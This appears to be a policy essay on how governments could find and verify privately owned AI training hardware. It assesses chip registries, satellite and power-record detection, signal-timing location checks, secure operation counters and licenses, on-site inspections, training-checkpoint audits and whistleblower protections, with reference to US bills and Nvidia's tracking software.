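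*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. It estimates that a rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but setting the cutoff requires knowing the size of the largest run. If that run's developer owns the datacenter and keeps the figure secret, the regulator has to guess the cutoff for everyone else.

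*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes attaching duties to companies instead of models, for instance to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Auditors already check spending, and it counts whether the developer rents cloud computing or buys its own chips. A company-based rule also covers risks that arise before a model is finished or from the way a company uses it internally. Like a high compute threshold, it would miss a small laboratory that makes a dangerous model cheaply. None of these proposals, including this one, covers an organization that buys one server and downloads someone else's model.

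### The frontier and yesterday's frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More people can reach a given level of capability, and the developers with the most compute use the same improvements to reach higher levels. A government can therefore lose track of who has older capabilities while still seeing where new ones appear.

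For now, the newest capabilities still appear at companies with very large clusters, and private ownership doesn't hide a campus that draws hundreds of megawatts. A government that stops monitoring these companies loses its warning of what capabilities are coming. It already can't monitor who has capabilities that were recently at the frontier, because nobody can count the copies of GLM-5.3 or say who runs them. If cyber capabilities are typical, a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model may be available for download about half a year later. Defenders can use that time to fix software and prepare other defenses.

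The interval depends on decisions by a few companies as well as on technology. The leading models in Artificial Analysis' ranking of large open models all come from Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If these developers stopped publishing weights, private owners would fall further behind the frontier each month but keep every model they had already downloaded.

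## How could a government check hardware that no cloud company watches?

Nobody can count downloaded models, but the chips that train and run them are physical objects, so a government can trace their sales, look for the power and cooling they need, build checks into them, or rely on people who have been inside the datacenter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, and only two include customer checks by compute providers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks, the search for hidden facilities will be the first measure to fail.

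Three cluster sizes are useful for testing these measures. In 90 days, 32,000 H100s can complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and 3,200 can complete one of 10^25 FLOP. The US remote-access rule starts to apply at about 760 H100s.

### Sales records and a chip registry

Chipmakers know how many accelerators they ship, and server makers know who ordered the finished machines. Working from outside these companies, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit is not very reassuring, because a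 million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40 percent utilization.

A government could learn more than Epoch AI because it can compel companies to report. The chipmaker would report the serial numbers it sold to each server maker, and the server maker would report the buyer and the delivery address. The buyer would confirm that the machines had arrived, and would report again if it moved, sold or scrapped them. If both the seller and the buyer had to report a resale, a report from only one of them would alert officials to a missing machine. The registry would need to name the operator as well as the legal owner.

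Cluster size matters less for a registry than for a search. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a strict registry that tracks every new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to installation. A few hundred chips are easier to steal in transit than 30,000, but there is no cluster size below which the method stops working. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) similarly concludes that chain-of-custody checks could work even if a developer split its work among fairly small clusters. Suppose eight companies each bought 600 H100s for a joint training run. A registry of holdings above 500 chips would list all eight, but it would not show that they were training the same model.

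The paperwork would be manageable, because at most about 40,000 owners could hold 500 or more of the 20.2 million chips. A hospital with 80 chips would not have to file.

The United States has tried only parts of this. The 1997 supercomputer law required exporters to report serial numbers, and the Biden administration's plan for reports on large clusters never took effect. TechSpot reported in 2025 that BIS had no information about where exported AI chips were. According to HotHardware's *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, Nvidia had said it "cannot track products after they are sold", although that statement concerned small second-hand computers. Epoch AI now uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has, but national totals don't identify owners.

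In the Megaspeed case, comparing import figures with Nvidia's inventory showed that chips were missing but not where they had gone. Inspectors taking an inventory can also be deceived, which was allegedly the purpose of the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. They therefore need to read serial numbers electronically from running machines, since a smuggler can copy a label.

### Power and satellite images

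An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including overheads, so the 32,000 chips would draw about 45 megawatts, the 3,200 about 4.5 megawatts, and the 760 about 1 megawatt.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find large sites and estimate their size. They start with news reports, company announcements and permits, then buy satellite images. Three features together distinguish an AI datacenter from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The researchers then convert the cooling equipment into chips:

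IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of servers and networks

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listing the towers' water flow implied almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 45 megawatts, that range is 32 to 63 megawatts, enough for roughly 23,000 to 45,000 H100s. A government could be confident that it had found a large AI site, but not that the owner could finish a training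 run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

The type of chip adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s on 170 megawatts, or about 480 per megawatt. Figures in Epoch AI's directory put Colossus 2 at almost 1,200 per megawatt. An analyst who misjudged the chips could get a site's computing capacity wrong by a factor of two, even with a perfect power estimate.

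Images can also show whether a building is in use. Epoch AI concluded that one of the Horinger buildings was operating partly because an August 2026 image showed colored streaks where the cooling fans were turning. But relying on visible cooling equipment can lead to large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard datacenters have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet each can hold tens of thousands of accelerators.

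Epoch AI, a small research group with no legal powers, estimated on December 3, 2026 that its directory covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. The group concentrates on the biggest sites and acknowledges that many datacenters below 100 megawatts may together hold much of the rest.

### Where detection breaks down

Datacenters below about 10 megawatts are much harder to detect by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of an image classifier that found every datacenter above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They equate 10 megawatts with 10,000 H100s, assuming about 1 kilowatt per chip. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including overheads, the number is closer to 7,000.

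Cooling explains most of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs large cooling towers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have them. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chiller as a hotel or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Infrared images might help identify a datacenter, because it stays at nearly the same temperature all day, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers it unlikely that satellite imagery can distinguish AI datacenters from others. This limitation matters most for the cluster of 3,200 chips, which would use about as much power as many ordinary datacenters.

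Electricity records have a similar limit. A datacenter uses a large, steady amount of power day and night, while an office uses much less after dark. An electricity company can easily see a continuous load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw similar loads, and the United States has at least 137 of these mines. A load of 100 kilowatts looks like that of any of several million mid-sized commercial customers. An owner with its own gas generators may not appear in these records at all.

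These limits apply to owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a concealed government site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They caution that the 10-megawatt limit comes from one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better.

### Two disclosure bills with other aims

Two bills in Congress would give the US government better records of datacenters, although neither is about AI safety. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act in June 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), operators of AI facilities above 50 megawatts would have to report their environmental impact to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. Operators six months late could face a penalty based on the facility's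 size and the length of the delay.

The bill's threshold of 50 megawatts is enough to power about 36,000 H100s. An owner of 32,000, which draw 45 megawatts, could stay below it and still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The bill counts connected facilities as one, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting a campus into smaller buildings. The European reporting duty for datacenters starts at 500 kilowatts, a hundredth of the American figure.

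The second bill, the Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October, would require operators to disclose who owns each datacenter, how much energy and water it uses, and which supply costs might be passed on to other utility customers (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*). The ownership disclosure is the more useful part here. The Energy Information Administration would publish this information. Fines for missing, incomplete or misleading reports could reach $1 million a day, while California's AI law allows $1 million per violation.

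Vindman wants to inform residents who worry about their household bills and water supply. Neither bill would require an operator to report its chips or training runs, but an official could use the power and ownership data to choose which sites to ask about. Both bills would lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Barragán's party will then control the House.

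### How a signal can locate a chip

A location check relies on the time a signal needs to travel. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the answer takes. The chip cannot be farther away than

greatest distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

In optical fiber, a signal covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within one millisecond, it must be within 100 kilometers. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The owner can delay an answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Cables rarely run straight, so real estimates are less precise, but answers to several servers help narrow them down.

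Tim Fist, a former engineer whom TechSpot cites, expects the method to identify which country the hardware is in. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would usually be enough to tell a datacenter in Singapore or Malaysia from one in mainland China, though it might not distinguish one in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia.

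An owner could try to extract a chip's secret key and put it in a computer in Singapore, which would respond in place of the chip in Shenzhen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2025 that chips were probably not secure enough to prevent such tampering. An owner could also disconnect the chip. That would be suspicious, but some legitimate datacenters are cut off from the internet for security, so officials would have to visit to find out why a chip had stopped responding.

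### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install the software themselves, and it reads data from their GPUs, Tom's Hardware reported. It also uses communication delays to estimate where the chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The software is free and covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs, fewer than half the number in Colossus 1.

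On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to verify that its products are where they should be. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the reports don't cover the H100 or H200. The requirement also applies only to companies that rent out chips, so a foreign manufacturer that buys 3,200 accelerators for its own use doesn't appear to be covered.

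The Chip Security Act would require tracking for advanced chips exported from the United States. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a House version. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways a company could comply under the draft: inspections of the facility, its own attestations, or signals from the chips. A timed signal would give officials a measurement that is harder for the company to falsify than an attestation, which is another form of self-reporting.

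In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to that association, but Foster, a former chip designer, says its representatives told him privately that they could do it. They never put this in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and complains that the industry demands global-scale testing before it will accept any deployment requirement. The prototypes are good evidence that the measurement works, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand a smuggler who has the chip in a workshop for months.

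By December 4, 2026, the bill was close to passing. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott had approved including it in the annual defense bill, along with two other export-control measures. Politico called this a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, but Congress had not yet voted on the package. The day Scott gave his approval, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's reinstated chief executive, acknowledged to the committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

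The act would help officials learn that a chip sold to Malaysia was now in China, but not who was using it or what it was computing. Because the act covers exports, it would not apply to chips an American developer installs in Texas.

### Chips that count or ration their work

A training threshold requires a count of operations, which a chip could in principle provide. The manufacturer would give each chip a secret key and a counter that the owner could not reset. From time to time, the chip would send a signed statement, called an attestation, listing its identity, software version and total operations. An official could check the signature with the matching public key, then add up the totals for all the chips at a site.

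The European firm that owns 2,900 H100s reports a training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Secure counters on its chips would give the AI Office an upper limit on the run's compute that did not depend on the firm's logs. If the counters showed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole period, the run could not have reached 10^25. If they showed 3 × 10^25, the firm would have to explain the difference, much of which could be inference or failed experiments. A more precise answer would require the chips to attest to which program they ran and which model they updated.

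A renewable license would go further, because the chip would stop or slow down when its allowance ran out. An H100 working at 40 percent utilization would use up a license for 10^21 FLOP in about 29 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP would use 10,000 of these licenses, so the issuer would know roughly how much computing each owner did. With offline licensing, the owner could load a signed license file into the chip without connecting it to the internet, which would suit secure sites that can't accept a permanent outside connection.

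Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, three of which include offline licensing. They write that designs for monitoring chips are not yet finished and leave the details to future work. Extracted keys are also a worse problem for offline licensing than for location checks, because an owner that could forge a license or reset a counter could train without limit in its own building. Before relying on such a system, a government would need independent specialists to attack real chips with full physical access and publish how much time and money a successful attack took.

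Five of the proposals would instead limit how fast chips can exchange data, so that an owner could run finished models on them but not join thousands together for training. Methods such as DiLoCo make this limit less effective because they train models with less communication between chips.

### Inspectors and audits of training records

An inspector on site can see things that no outside measurement reveals, such as serial numbers, network cables and a second room of servers. For sites that owners have declared, Koopmanschap and Barten describe a demanding regime with permanent inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, independent devices that measure power and network traffic, and a power supply that officials can cut if doubts remain. They consider this regime technically sufficient to prevent violations, but they did not examine whether companies and governments would accept it.

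To check undeclared sites, inspectors need the right to visit at short notice, which American officials did not have when they tried to check exported supercomputers in China. Domestic visits avoid that problem but still need staff. To visit 40,000 registered holdings once every five years, the United States would need about 180 two-person teams, each completing 45 visits a year. At $200,000 per inspector, the teams would cost around $70 million a year, more than the $55 million that BIS had for all its export enforcement. Most of the 40,000 holdings would be outside the United States, though, so other governments would have to do much of the work. Random visits to a small share of sites would cost far less and could still deter violations if the penalties were high.

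Officials can't tell how a model was trained by inspecting the machines, so they would also need to audit the training records. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An auditor could pick some intervals at random, rerun the training from one saved copy to the next with the recorded data and settings, and compare the result with the later copy. The auditor would have to allow for small numerical differences, which are normal between runs.

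For a run divided into 100 intervals, rerunning five would take about 5 percent of the original compute, or four and a half days on the 3,200 chips. If the developer had falsified ten intervals, five random checks would have about a 42 percent chance of catching at least one. Twenty checks would raise the chance to about 90 percent.

A developer that wants to stay below a threshold is more likely to omit work from its records than to invent it. The auditor must therefore also check that the first saved copy contains only random starting values and that the last one matches the released model. If ten days of training were missing between those two, the saved copies would show a jump that the recorded data could not explain. Generating synthetic data counts toward the European total, but it is harder to audit this way because a developer may have done it in separate jobs.

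### Whistleblowers

People who work at a site may notice a violation long before an inspector arrives. Five of the eight proposals include protections for whistleblowers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programs among the few methods that could work for small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic because small sites employ fewer people. Both views can be right, because a large project split among eight sites still has nearly as many researchers who know about it, while a small project at a single hidden site may have only a few insiders.

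If each insider had a 2 percent chance of reporting a violation and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 98 percent with 200 insiders but only 33 percent with 20. In reality, colleagues influence one another, and a frightening employer could silence all of them. Protection against dismissal helps, though California's AI law limits it to certain safety staff. Rewards could also help if officials verify each tip, because a rival or an angry former employee may invent one. Whistleblowers in an authoritarian state may face prison, and foreign laws cannot protect them.

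### Back doors, secrecy and lost sales

Nvidia objects most strongly to any mechanism that could disable a chip. In August 2025, it said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers would exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Earlier that year, Foster had told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. By contrast, the draft of the Chip Security Act described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It also excludes consumer hardware and postpones more intrusive measures until after a study.

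That is a good reply for location checks, because a chip doesn't need an off switch to answer a timed signal. It doesn't answer the objection to renewable licenses, which are useful only if a chip stops or slows down without a valid license. A thief who stole the issuer's signing key could give unlimited licenses to smugglers, and someone who blocked renewals could shut down a hospital's servers.

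Licenses would also give the issuer a lot of power. A government could refuse them to a political opponent's company, or to a whole country during a trade dispute. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring two independent bodies to approve a refusal, allowing appeals to a court, and exempting small holdings. But foreign customers would still depend on another government's restraint, which many of them hope to avoid by buying their own machines.

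Checking private hardware also raises concerns about surveillance and trade secrets. If a registry leaked, companies could see how much capacity their competitors have, and usage data can reveal when a company is preparing a new model. An auditor who reruns training needs the code and data, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The auditor could work on the developer's premises and take away only the result. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic proofs of training that would not reveal the data. Location checks expose much less, but Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say in its announcement whether BIS will receive location data other than through audits.

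Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that vetted customers now face "an entirely new layer of compliance". He said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval, which suggests that buyers may accept tracking in return for faster licenses.

Customers who refuse extra checks could buy Chinese chips instead. While Huawei's output remains limited, the United States can impose some checks without losing many sales. That advantage would shrink faster if Washington could turn off a customer's chips than if it required only a registry or a location check.

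### Which measures work on chips already sold?

Millions of accelerators are already in datacenters, and their owners have no reason to volunteer for new restrictions. Some measures would work much better than others on this hardware.

| Measure | Effective on chips already sold? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Yes, if owners must declare what they have | Smuggled and second-hand chips |
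| Satellite images and power records | Yes | Sites below about 10 megawatts |
| Location software | Partly | The owner has to install it, and older chips are less secure |
| Secure counters and renewable licenses | Mostly not | They need tamper-resistant hardware |
| Inspections and audits | Yes | Access, staff and trade secrets |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Few insiders at small sites |

Developers might be able to add some licensing functions to existing chips through a firmware update, but an owner could decline to install it. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that devices outside the chip, such as power and network monitors, might verify hardware that has no security of its own. They say it is unclear whether these would work in every case.

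The chips in use today will soon provide a small share of the world's computing power. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales have, their share will fall to 40 percent in one year and 16 percent in two. Requiring secure hardware in new chips could therefore cover most computing power fairly quickly. But it would do little about an owner who keeps 3,200 H100s, which could still complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days for as long as they last.
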